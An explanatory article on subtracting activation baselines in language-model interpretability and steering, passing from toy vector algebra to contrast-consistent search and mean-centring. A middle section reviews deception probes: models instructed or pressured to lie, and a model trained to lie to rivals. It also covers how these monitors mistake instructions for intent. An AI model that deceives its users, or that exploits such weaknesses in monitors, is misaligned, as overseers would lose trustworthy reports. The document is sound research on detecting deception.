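# Subtracting a baseline in interpretability and steering: what it removes, what it loses and what it adds

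## What does subtracting a baseline do to a model's activations?

Baseline subtraction is a way of studying or steering a language model by subtracting one set of its activations, the numbers it computes internally, from another. For example, a researcher who wants to know how a model represents flattery runs it on a flattering text and a plain one, subtracts the plain text's activations from the flattering text's, and treats the remainder as the model's representation of flattery. This assumes that whatever the two sets of activations share will cancel. A large part of interpretability, the field that tries to explain what happens inside neural networks, depends on this method.

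A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. The list has a fixed number of entries (5,376 in Google's Gemma 3 27B), so we can treat it as a vector, an arrow with a length and a direction. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer reads the activation it receives and adds its own result to it rather than replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. At any depth, it is the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far.

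Subtraction is useful only if a feature of the text, such as its topic or tone, corresponds to something that can be subtracted. Researchers usually assume that a feature is a direction. In older models that gave each word one vector, for example, "king" minus "queen" came out close to "man" minus "woman", as if a single gender vector separated both pairs. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence since then, which is mixed. Many features behave like directions, but some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. One well-known set of word vectors solved 75 percent of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30 percent in a larger one. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim that features are directions means little unless it specifies the model, layer, feature and dataset.

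In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) state the exact condition that subtraction needs. A model is additively linear for a feature if changing only that feature always changes the activations by the same vector. A looser version lets the vector's length vary but not its direction. Across 46 image models, they found a consistent direction for the change from two to three within any one type of picture (handwritten digits, fingers, dots or spheres), but a direction taken from one type fitted another type better than chance in only 47 percent of the comparisons.

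Five things commonly serve as the baseline:

- A matched prompt is a second input that differs from the first only in the feature of interest, for example the same question with the opposite answer attached; most of the steering methods that Im and Li (2025) compare in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* start from such contrast pairs.
- An average is the mean activation over many inputs, as in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), where a concept's vector is the activation on a request to talk about the concept minus the mean over 100 unrelated nouns.
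- A corrupted run is a second pass through the same model on an altered input, usually one on which the behaviour under study disappears.
- An earlier layer is the same token's residual stream at a shallower depth, and subtracting it leaves exactly the sum of what the layers in between wrote.
- The original model is the model before fine-tuning, which a researcher runs on the same text as the fine-tuned one to see what the extra training changed.

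### An activation as a sum

To see what cancels, it helps to write an activation as a sum of parts. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, used three: some amount of the target feature, an offset common to all activations (one of significant size, by their account), and noise. That is enough to motivate subtracting an average, but it leaves out the case where two features act jointly. A fuller version is

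activation = shared offset + nuisance features + target feature + interactions + noise

Nuisance features, such as topic, style or answer letter, affect the activation but are not what the researcher is studying. An interaction is a part of the activation that depends on two features together. For example, if a model represents flattery in a job reference differently from flattery in a love letter, no single flattery vector plus a single genre vector will add up to the right total in both. Noise here means everything about a particular text that the researcher has not listed, such as a name, a turn of phrase or the token that ends the sentence. It is not randomness in the model, which computes the same activation each time it reads the same text, apart from rounding differences.

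Analysis of variance, or ANOVA, splits measurements into the separate effects of several factors and their interactions. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, applied much the same split to activations from GPT-2, BERT, BLOOM and Llama 2. They wrote each activation as the sum of a global mean, an effect of the token's position, an effect of the surrounding text, and a residual. The position and text effects were nearly at right angles, which made them easy to separate. The residual included all interactions between position and text, which could not be separated from noise because each text has only one token at each position.

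In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) examined whether the interactions are small enough to ignore, using small transformers that they trained on artificial sequences. They write an activation as the sum of a global mean, a vector for the task and a vector for the current token. This sum holds only where the interaction between task and token is negligible. The structure they describe broke down on sequences with a string of nested brackets scattered through random tokens.

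Now subtract one activation from another, term by term.

- The shared offset is the same on both sides, so it vanishes.
- A nuisance feature vanishes if both sides have it to the same degree. Otherwise the surplus stays, and anything that only the baseline had enters with a minus sign: a cooking text minus a football text contains "minus football", which was in neither activation.
- The target feature survives whole if the baseline lacks it, shrinks if the baseline has some of it, and disappears if the baseline has just as much.
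- An interaction between the target and a nuisance feature survives even perfect matching. The topic may be present on both sides, but the combination of topic and concept is present on only one.
- Noise does not cancel unless the two sides happen to share it. In general the noise of the baseline adds to the noise that was already there.

All this assumes that a given part has the same vector on both sides of the subtraction. That is a fair starting assumption for two prompts at the same layer of the same model, but it is less safe across layers or models. Song and Zhong report that activations in GPT-2 grow more than a hundredfold in length across the layers, so the offset at one layer need not match the offset at another.

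### A worked example

Suppose a model's activations have four orthogonal coordinates: the shared offset, the topic, the concept of interest, and the interaction of topic with concept. A text on the topic that expresses the concept has the activation (10, 2, 1, 0). The same text without the concept has (10, 2, 0, 0).

These two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.995, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. The first has a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with the concept's own direction, (0, 0, 1, 0), because the offset is much larger than the rest of the activation. Anyone who used the raw activation as a "concept vector" would mostly be using the offset. The table gives the results of four subtractions.

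| Case | Activation | Baseline | Difference | Cosine with concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pair | (10, 2, 1, 0) | (10, 2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1.00 |
| Topics differ | (10, 2, 1, 0) | (10, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 1, 0) | 0.45 |
| Concept on both sides | (10, 2, 1, 0) | (10, 2, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | undefined |
| Matched pair with interaction | (10, 2, 1, 1) | (10, 2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0.71 |

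Subtraction works as intended for the matched pair. With mismatched topics it still helps a good deal, from 0.10 to 0.45, but most of the resulting vector is topic. When both texts express the concept, it cancels out, though the researcher can at least see the problem because the result is all zeros. Combining the two faults is worse. If both texts express the concept and only the first is on the topic, the difference is (0, 2, 0, 0). This vector looks normal, so the researcher would name it after the concept even though it contains none of it.

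The row with the interaction is harder to judge because (0, 0, 1, 1) matches the change that the concept makes on this topic but not off it. On the topic, adding it to (10, 2, 0, 0) gives (10, 2, 1, 1), an activation the model itself produces. Adding it to (10, 0, 0, 0), the activation for a text off the topic, gives (10, 0, 1, 1), where the interaction coordinate is active although the topic is absent. No text in this toy model produces that activation.

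Averaging matched differences over many topics reduces the effect of each topic's interaction with the concept. Suppose the concept and its interactions with ten topics are all vectors of length 1, at right angles to one another. The average of the ten matched differences then has a cosine of 0.95 with the concept, but only 0.74 with the change that the concept makes on any one of those topics. The average is therefore nearly right for the concept in general but noticeably off for each particular text. It also covers only the topics that the researcher included.

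Brain researchers ran into this problem decades earlier. Alexander, Trengove and van Leeuwen (2015), in *Donders is dead*, trace the method to Franciscus Donders, who in the nineteenth century subtracted simple reaction times from reaction times in tasks that also required a choice, and took the difference as the time needed to choose. Early brain-scanning studies did the same with images. They added a mental process to a task and attributed any extra activity to that process. The inference depends on "pure insertion", the assumption that a new process can be added without changing the existing ones or setting off others. Friston and colleagues (1996), in *The trouble with cognitive subtraction*, objected that pure insertion assumes there are no interactions, when an experiment could test for them. In their object-naming experiment, part of the temporal lobe responded when people recognised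 an object, and retrieving the object's name changed that response profoundly, although retrieving a name did not activate the region by itself. A subtraction that looked at name retrieval alone would have missed the region's involvement. They proposed a factorial design instead, which varies both processes and measures every combination. In *Modules and brain mapping* (2011), Friston and Price listed the belief that extra activation belongs to the added process as their "first misconception", and described an interaction as "a difference in a difference".

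The same test works on activations. It takes four texts, two on the topic and two off it, with the concept present in one of each pair. In the toy model, adding the concept changes the activations by (0, 0, 1, 1) on the topic and by (0, 0, 1, 0) off it. Subtracting the off-topic difference from the on-topic difference leaves (0, 0, 0, 1), which is the interaction alone. If the concept were one fixed vector, the result would be zero up to noise. In real language models, the concept is not one fixed vector. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that the question a model was answering accounted for 42 percent of the variation in direction among difference vectors for the same concept.

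### What subtraction costs in noise

The toy model had no noise, and this flatters subtraction. Take any one coordinate, let the noise on each side have variance σ², and let r be the correlation between the two. The variance of the difference is then

σ² + σ² − 2rσ² = 2(1 − r)σ²

If the activation and the baseline are unrelated, r is 0 and subtraction doubles the variance. At r = 1/2, the variance stays the same. The difference has less variance than the original activation only when r is above 1/2, and at r = 0.9 it has a fifth as much. So a baseline can remove the offset perfectly and still leave a noisier vector if it has little else in common with the text it is compared with.

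Subtracting an average over many inputs adds much less noise. If the activations are independent and each has variance σ², one activation minus the mean of 100 others has variance 1.01σ². But this baseline doesn't remove any of the effects of the particular text's incidental features.

The other way to reduce noise is to average the differences. With n independent pairs, the variance falls to 2(1 − r)σ²/n. Robertson and colleagues built 500 pairs from 100 questions and five prompt templates. If pairs with the same question or template share some of their noise, averaging all 500 reduces the variance less than averaging 500 independent pairs would.

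Noise matters more in high dimensions than in the four-coordinate example. If the concept again has length 1, but the space has 5,376 dimensions with noise of standard deviation 0.1 in each, the noise in a single activation has a length of about 7.3. The difference between the activations of two unrelated texts would have a cosine of roughly 0.10 with the concept, and averaging 100 such differences raises it to about 0.69. With 100 pairs in which the two texts' noise correlates at 0.9, the cosine is about 0.95.

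This is one reason to prefer matched pairs to two unmatched sets of texts, one with the concept and one without. For two unmatched sets of n texts each, the variance of the mean difference is 2σ²/n. When the correlation within pairs is r = 0.9, a hundred matched pairs give the same variance as two unmatched sets of a thousand texts each.

Matched pairs and unmatched sets also differ in how well they cancel nuisance features such as topic. The topic cancels exactly in a matched pair, but in unmatched sets it cancels only as far as the two sets are balanced. If each text in the example has an even chance of being on the topic, the difference between two sets of 50 will typically have a topic coordinate of about 0.2, and larger sets will shrink it. Larger sets do not remove a systematic imbalance. If 70 percent of the texts with the concept are on the topic and 30 percent of the others are,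 the difference settles at (0, 0.8, 1, 0), which has a cosine of 0.78 to the concept.

This advantage comes from writing the texts so that every topic and turn of phrase occurs equally on both sides, not from the arithmetic of pairing. The average of the paired differences equals the difference of the two averages, so shuffling the pairs leaves the mean-difference vector unchanged. No photograph has an exact twin that differs only in the number of objects, so Sonthalia and colleagues paired images one to one to minimize the total distance between partners, assuming that images with nearby activations are alike in everything but the target. This matching gives a fairer picture of how well the individual differences agree, but as long as every image keeps a partner, it cannot remove an imbalance from their average.

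Im and Li prove that the mean difference is the constant vector that minimises the average squared error when added to the negative member of each pair to predict the positive one. If every pair differs by the same vector, the mean difference recovers it exactly. The theorem holds for any set of pairs, including badly built ones. If the positive texts are all longer as well as more flattering, the mean difference also includes the difference in length.

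## Do contrast pairs isolate the idea they are built around?

The matched prompt gives a researcher the most control of the five baselines, because the researcher decides what the two texts in a contrast pair have in common. Truth is a good feature to try this on because many questions have known answers, which lets researchers check whether a probe (a simple classifier, usually linear, that reads a feature from activations) detects truth or something else.

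### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a way to read what a model represents as true even when its output is false. They wanted to do this without labels, since people cannot label the answers to questions that are too hard for them. Their method, contrast-consistent search, uses contrast pairs instead:

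1. Take a yes/no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". One of the two texts is true and the other is false, but the method does not use the information about which is which.
2. Run the model on both texts and record the activation at the last token of each.
3. Subtract the mean activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and the mean of all the "No" texts from each "No" text.
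4. Train a probe that turns each centred activation into a probability that the text is true.
5. To answer a question, average the probability that its "Yes" text is true with one minus the probability that its "No" text is true.

The third step is there because the most obvious difference between the two texts is their last word. In the additive model, let t be +1 if the right answer is yes and −1 if it is no, and let "truth" be a vector that the model adds for true texts and subtracts for false ones. Then

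"Yes" activation = shared offset + question + "Yes" + t × truth

"No" activation = shared offset + question + "No" − t × truth

Centring each group removes the offset and the answer word. The question is the same in both texts, so taking the difference cancels it and leaves 2t × truth. This works only if the right answer is yes for some questions and no for others. If it were always yes, t would always be +1, the truth vector would be part of each group's mean, and centring would remove it too.

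Contrast-consistent search doesn't compute the difference directly. It trains the probe with two losses, which are penalties that training tries to make small. If p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" text and p⁻ the probability for the "No" text, they are

consistency loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. It pushes the probe to ignore whatever the two texts share, much as subtraction would. A probe could satisfy it by outputting 0.5 every time. The confidence loss penalizes this because it is zero only when one of the two probabilities is zero. Neither loss determines which end of the scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored each probe with each end as "true" and reported the higher accuracy.

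The method answered 71.2 percent of questions correctly, averaged over ten datasets and five models. Burns and colleagues left a sixth model out of the average because it had trained on most of the datasets. Asking the models directly gave 67.2 percent after a correction for their bias towards one answer, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7 percent. In one test, they put a series of wrongly answered questions before each prompt. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the method's accuracy on that model went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. The method seemed to have found something closer to the model's knowledge than to its output. Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would be consistent across negation.

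### Any feature of the question passes the test

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that this argument fails. Any property that a question either has or lacks, such as mentioning an animal, defines a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, where h is 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't.

- Its consistency loss is (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = (h − h)² = 0.
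- Its confidence loss is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is always 0.
- Its final answer is (h + 1 − (1 − h))/2 = h.

The probe therefore has the best possible loss, and its "answer" to every question is whether the question mentions an animal. A second theorem, for a symmetrical version of the confidence loss, states that for any probe and any set of answers, another probe gives those answers with exactly the same loss. So a probe that tracks another feature can have as low a loss as one that tracks truth. The theorems don't establish whether a linear probe can express these other solutions or whether training would find them, so experiments have to test both.

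In the first experiment, Farquhar and colleagues used film reviews, with pairs that ended in "positive" and "negative" instead of "Yes" and "No". They added the word "Banana" to the end of both prompts in a random half of the pairs, and "Shed" to both prompts in the rest. They trained 50 probes, each from a different random starting point, on layer 30 of DeepMind's Chinchilla-70B model. The probes recovered the sentiment of the reviews well on the unmodified prompts. With the extra words, accuracy on sentiment fell to 50 percent, which is chance, and many of the probes separated "Banana" prompts from "Shed" prompts with 100 percent accuracy. Principal component analysis (which finds the directions along which data vary most) and k-means clustering, two standard methods that have no consistency loss, also picked up the random word.

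A stray "Banana" is unlikely in real data, so the second experiment used an opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then randomly included either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". The probes predicted Alice's opinion and did poorly on the actual sentiment. Results on the smaller model T5-11B were similar. On an instruction-tuned version of T5, the effect was as clear only when Alice repeated the opinion several times.

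The random-word result has held up better than the Alice result. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) repeated both experiments on other models. With random words, contrast-consistent search on Mistral-7B got 53 percent of sentiments right, against 94 percent for a probe trained with labels. With Alice's opinion in the prompt, most probes on the same model also dropped to near chance, but only a few learned the opinion instead. Alice's opinion had more effect on other models, though less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported.

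### Why a word in both texts does not cancel

These results seem puzzling at first, because "Banana" is in both members of the pair and subtraction should remove it. The consistency loss should also penalize a probe that simply detects "Banana", since it would give both members a high probability, and the two would add up to about 2 rather than 1.

The probe in the theorem suggests the answer. It gives a high probability to a text with "positive" and "Banana", and to a text with "negative" and "Shed", but a low probability to the two other combinations. So it detects whether exactly one of two things is true of the text: that it contains "Banana", or that it contains "negative". Logicians call this exclusive or, usually written XOR. In the terms of the additive model, it is an interaction between the distractor and the answer word. If we write each feature as +1 or −1, the interaction is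 simply their product:

| Text ends with | Answer word | Distractor | Answer word × distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| "positive. Banana" | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| "negative. Banana" | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| "positive. Shed" | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| "negative. Shed" | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The distractor has the same value in both members of a pair, so it cancels. The product has opposite values, so it doubles. Centring doesn't help either. Among the "positive" texts the product is +1 as often as −1, so its mean is zero and there is nothing to subtract. If d is +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed", what remains after both subtractions is

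difference = 2t × truth + 2d × interaction

An unsupervised method has no reason to prefer one of these terms except size.

This explanation works only if models represent such a combination along a direction of its own. Laurito and colleagues cite evidence that models do this for XORs of unrelated features, though it's hard to see why they would, since nothing in the text depends on whether exactly one of "Banana" and "negative" is present. The evidence comes from an experiment on LLaMA-2-13B that used true and false statements about where cities are. Half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:", and each had a version with "not" in it. At layer 14, linear probes could detect almost perfectly whether a statement began with "Alice", whether it contained "not", and whether exactly one of these was true. After the statements with "not" and those without it were centred separately, as contrast-consistent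 search does with its two answers, no linear probe could detect whether a statement contained "not", but one could still detect "has Alice XOR has not".

A control experiment makes it unlikely that probes can read the XOR only because an activation has thousands of dimensions, one of which might fit any pattern by chance. The experiment shuffled the numbers within each of the model's weight matrices, which keeps their overall statistics but destroys what the model learned in training. Probes on the shuffled model could still read "Alice" and "not", because the same word always starts from the same vector. On the XOR they did no better than 75 percent, which a probe can reach by detecting whether either word is present. Training therefore helps make the XOR readable, though nobody has established how. The model may compute one feature slightly differently when the other is present, for example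 because the same attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens) carry both. A probe could read the XOR from any consistent difference of this kind.

The XOR directions are also weak. In LLaMA-2-13B, "not" lay along the direction with the most variance and "Alice" along the third, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth onwards. This interaction is small enough to reasonably ignore in raw activations, but it may be the largest component left after centring removes the answer word and pairing removes everything about the question that both texts share.

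Laurito and colleagues tried to remove the interaction with a better baseline. They average the two activations in each pair, which cancels truth and keeps what the texts share. They then use a clustering algorithm to group the pairs by these averages, and centre the "positive" and "negative" texts separately within each group. If all the texts in a group end in "Banana", d is constant in that group, so the interaction is part of the group's mean and centring removes it. This raised accuracy from 53 to 77 percent in the random-word experiment, and from 56 to 77 percent in the experiment with Alice's opinion. The method works on distractors that are prominent enough to form their own groups. Each group must also contain some pairs where the "positive" text is right and some where the "negative" text is right, or centring would remove truth as well.

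A normalisation that went further and removed every interaction between the question and the answer word would also remove truth, because truth is one of those interactions. Neither "Yes" nor the question "Are cats mammals?" is true or false by itself. Only the combination has a truth value. In the notation above, truth is the right answer multiplied by the answer word, and the unwanted term is the distractor multiplied by the answer word. The researcher therefore has to specify which interaction to keep, but the method was meant to work without that knowledge.

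### What later work kept and dropped

Contrast-consistent search is now mostly used as a baseline. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed each of its losses in turn on activations from Llama-2-7b. On Amazon reviews, the full method got 93 percent right, the confidence loss alone got 94 percent, and the consistency loss alone got only 67 percent. So the consistency loss, which expresses the logic of negation, contributed little on this dataset. The confidence loss prevents answers of 0.5, but it also pulls the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot. In a set of contrast pairs, these directions often include the feature that the pairs were built around.

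Schouten and Bloem replaced both losses with a calculation that has an exact solution. It looks for directions along which the differences between the members of a pair vary much more than the individual activations do, and gives each direction a score. One score should stand out if the pairs isolate one feature, and one did on the Amazon reviews. The scores were more spread out on the datasets where contrast-consistent search gave different results from different starting points.

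On COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects, the top two scores both stood out. The direction with the highest score tracked whether an answer described something pleasant. For instance, the options after "A man cut in front of me in the long line" were "I confronted him" and "I smiled at him". The second direction predicted the right answer 70 percent of the time. Contrast-consistent search averaged 59 percent, and the best of its 30 runs did slightly worse than the second direction. This failure is simpler than the one with "Banana", since the two answers differed in sentiment and nothing would have cancelled that difference. A researcher can spot signs of a problem like this in the scores, but someone still has to read the examples to learn what each direction means.

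Separate centring is still in use. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) applied it to Llama 3.1 8B in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, which tested several ways of getting correct answers without labels for the task itself. On school maths problems, adding a sentence in which someone agreed with one of two solutions lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation lowered it by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2. Nearly every method sorted a set of political claims by political leaning, even when the question in the prompt was whether they were factually correct.

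Canavan and colleagues also tested the case in which centring should remove truth, by training probes on solutions that were all correct or all incorrect. With only correct solutions, the probes became much worse, as the algebra predicts. With only incorrect ones, they did as well as on a balanced set, or better, which the additive model does not explain. Perhaps the probed model represented some incorrect solutions as much more wrong than others, so that t varied after all, but they did not test this.

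*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) keeps the idea of consistency but doesn't use activations. Its method searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. It scored 90.9 percent on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and 77.0 percent on maths problems, while contrast-consistent search scored 63.0 and 67.0 percent. Canavan and colleagues tested a similar method that requires less compute and uses only prompts, and it also sorted the political claims by leaning. Following the most prominent feature is therefore a general weakness of learning without labels, and subtraction affects which feature is the most prominent.

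### Deception probes and the instruction they contain

Labels seem to avoid this problem, and most recent deception probes use them. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research introduced pairs that differ in an instruction. One system prompt, the text that sets up a conversation, asks the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other asks it to pretend to be a deceptive one. The researchers then insert the same true fact as the model's reply to both. The probe skips the last few tokens of the reply, so it reads only the part where the sentence could still end truthfully or falsely. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) still uses this design, with 306 true facts, and quotes the original rationale that the difference "should represent the model's 'intent' to complete the fact deceptively".

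This contrast pair is about as clean as one can get, because the topic, style and wording of the reply are identical. But the instructions differ, and in every pair the label "intends to deceive" coincides with the label "was told to be deceptive". Subtraction cannot separate the two, however many pairs a researcher collects.

The probes do transfer to some realistic cases. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 on tests such as concealed insider trading. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a random deceptive response above a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a lower score means the probe tends to rank honest responses above deceptive ones.

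In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found much weaker results on a wider range of tests. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction, facts, layer and token position. The choice of instruction explained 70.6 percent of the variance in performance, compared with 2.5 percent for the choice of facts and 2.7 percent for the layer. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction explained 71.0 percent.

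With the original instructions, the average score over ten datasets was 0.689. The score was 0.984 on a dataset in which the prompt told the model to lie, but 0.374 on questions from MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie about things they know. A pair of instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised the MASK score to 0.697. Natarajan and colleagues also picked the best instruction for each dataset, which gave an average of 0.797, but this figure is optimistic because they chose using scores on the same datasets. Probes trained directly on each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Such probes can exploit quirks of their dataset, but the result suggests that the activations contained usable information that the instruction pairs missed.

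Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the pairs capture an intent to deceive and not the content of a reply. The facts had little effect, which supports the claim about content. But that doesn't show that the probe detects intent, because the facts would have just as little effect on a probe that detects the instruction. They also note that earlier researchers found false positives from these probes on fiction and role-play, where a model says false things without deceiving anyone.

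Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, tested the two readings more directly with a small game. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In an experiment modeled on the instruction pairs, Jayabahu inserted replies that didn't mention the bit, so none of them was false under either instruction. A probe trained to tell the honest instruction from the deceptive one still scored between 0.989 and 1.000, so a high score on instruction pairs doesn't require any lies in the data. The probe scored between 0.66 and 0.95 on games and wordings it had not seen in training.

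The probe could still be reading intent, since a model may intend to lie before it has said anything false. If so, the probe should distinguish cases where the model obeys the deceptive instruction from cases where it tells the truth anyway. Jayabahu tested this with five wordings of the instruction, training on four and testing on the fifth. Only two of the five tests had enough cases of each kind, and the scores were 0.607 and 0.080. This is too little data to settle the matter, but a detector of intent should not produce either score.

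Jayabahu also gives a formula for how often the two labels agree when a model receives both instructions equally often:

agreement = ½ × ((1 − lying rate when told to be honest) + lying rate when told to deceive)

The more reliably a model follows instructions, the less we can learn about lying from its instruction pairs, because the labels for what it was told to do and what it did agree more often. Gemma-2-9B followed the standard instructions every time, so the agreement was 1 and its behaviour could not be used to tell the labels apart. Llama-3.1-8B lied 11.8 percent of the time when told to be honest and 68.8 percent when told to deceive, which gives an agreement of about 0.785.

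Another check is to compare instructed deception with spontaneous deception, which occurs without an instruction. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) compared probes trained on each kind. Probes trained on spontaneous deception worked almost perfectly on instructed deception. Probes trained on instructed deception did worse on spontaneous cases than probes trained on such cases, and did no better than chance when they had to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty. We would expect this if instructed deception contains most of what is in spontaneous deception plus the effects of the instruction, and if probes trained on it rely partly on those effects.

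The same ambiguity affects probes for truth. When Jayabahu trained a truth probe only on conversations with allies, the true bit and the answer the model was supposed to give were always the same. Jayabahu then tested the probe on conversations with rivals, using a version of Gemma-2-9B trained with reinforcement learning to lie to rivals every time. The probe scored 0.006, an almost perfectly reversed ranking. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score does not show that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

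Prompt wording can produce a similar illusion. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 instructions about rivals and, for each one, trained a new probe on the ally conversations. These probes scored from 0.080 to 1.000 on the rival conversations. A single probe trained on another instruction scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14 without retraining. Most of the apparent change came from differences between the probes, not from changes in what the model represented.

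Training on both allies and rivals is a version of the factorial design that Friston and colleagues recommended for brain scans. It varies the true answer and the prescribed answer separately, so a probe for one can be distinguished from a probe for the other. The mixed probe had about twice as many training examples as the ally-only probe, so the comparison between them is not entirely fair. Its task was also easy, because the prompt stated the bit and the probe may have read a copy of it. When the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, a mixed probe on Gemma-2-9B stayed at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, so it was probably not just reading a word copied from the prompt. The design requires examples in which the model is known to be lying, and a developer monitoring a model that nobody has yet caught in a lie may not have any.

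## What should be subtracted when a concept has no opposite?

The contrast pairs for truth and deception used opposites. So did an early steering method called ActAdd, which took "love" and "hate" and subtracted the activations for one from those for the other. But "fantasy story" and "ocean" have no opposite, so a researcher who wants a vector for either one needs something else to subtract from the concept's activations. Researchers usually subtract the average activation over other texts, so the vector depends partly on which texts they choose.

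### Mean-centring

Jorgensen and colleagues introduced this solution for steering in 2023 under the name mean-centring. They start with a set of texts that show the target behaviour, such as 200 short fantasy stories, and treat each activation as the sum of target feature, shared offset and noise:

activation = α × f + b + v

Here α is how strongly the text shows the behaviour. If the v terms are independent and average to zero, the mean over many target texts approaches (average α) × f + b. The mean over a sample of ordinary training text should be close to b alone. Subtracting the second mean from the first leaves a multiple of f.

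Without centring, steering adds more of the offset to an activation that already contains it. Jorgensen and colleagues made vectors for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories at layer 29 of GPT-2 XL, then ranked the tokens each vector would promote if it went straight to the model's output. The uncentred vectors for all three genres had the same top five tokens: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". After centring, the fantasy list began with "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical", the science fiction list included "humankind" and "interstellar", and the sports list included "victorious" and "cheering".

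Mean-centring also worked for a concept that has an opposite. When GPT-2 Small was steered away from toxic comments, a centred vector made from affectionate texts reduced toxicity more than "Love" minus "Hate" did, and more than the same vector without centring.

Jorgensen and colleagues reported their largest gain on function vectors, which make a model carry out a task such as naming a country's capital. The simplest way to get one is to average the activations on prompts that contain several worked examples of the task. At layer 15 of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, centring the vectors by subtracting the training mean raised the average accuracy over six tasks from 29.2 to 45.7 percent. Most of the gain came from two tasks, naming capitals and translating English into French. At some layers centring did not help. Jorgensen and colleagues suspected that centring helps most where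 the shared offset is largest, but the size of the offset at each layer did not predict the gain.

Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, repeated the comparison on GPT-J with the best layer and settings for each method. Centring raised accuracy from 32.04 to 63.90 percent on capital cities, but only from 93.16 to 95.00 percent on capitalising a word. They also tested conceptors, matrices that rescale an activation along the directions in which the example activations lie. Conceptors scored 81.62 percent on capital cities without centring and 85.32 percent with it. The smaller gain makes sense if the offset harms steering by being added a second time, because a conceptor multiplies the activation and adds nothing to it.

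The derivation's weak point is its assumption that v averages out to zero. This holds only if the behaviour is the only consistent difference between the target texts and the baseline. GPT-3.5 wrote all the stories, each at most ten lines long, while the baseline consisted of web pages. The difference therefore contains a component for short GPT-3.5 stories and a negative web-page component, as well as the genre. At layer 1, the lowest-ranked tokens for both the centred fantasy and science fiction vectors included "News", "Reply" and "USD", which fits this explanation because these tokens are common on web pages but have no particular connection to either genre.

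### From web text to neighbouring examples

Researchers now often take the baseline from the same collection as the target. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes a common method for cases without matched opposites, which is to subtract the average activation over the full dataset from the average over the examples that show the behaviour. This removes the offset and anything else that all the examples share, such as their format, but it removes topics only if they are balanced between the two sets.

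It may look like a mistake to include the target examples in their own baseline, since that subtracts some of the signal. But if a fraction p of the dataset shows the behaviour, then

mean(all) = p × mean(with) + (1 − p) × mean(without)

mean(with) − mean(all) = (1 − p) × (mean(with) − mean(without))

If some of the baseline examples show the behaviour, the vector is shorter but has the same direction. When a fifth of them show it, the vector has 80 percent of the length it would have if none did, and a researcher can make up for this by steering with a larger multiplier. The overlap becomes a problem only when nearly every baseline example shows the behaviour, because too few are left to estimate its absence reliably.

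### How the vector depends on the comparison set

Changing the baseline to a different set of texts is another matter. For a target set A and two possible baselines B and C,

mean(A) − mean(C) = (mean(A) − mean(B)) + (mean(B) − mean(C))

Replacing baseline B with C adds mean(B) − mean(C) to the concept vector. This difference doesn't depend on A, so every concept vector built on B moves by the same amount in the same direction.

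Suppose activations have four orthogonal coordinates: the shared offset, story form, magic and an invented world. The average fantasy story has activation (10, 3, 2, 1).

| Baseline | Mean activation of baseline | Fantasy minus baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | (10, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 3, 2, 1) |
| Realistic stories | (10, 3, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 2, 1) |
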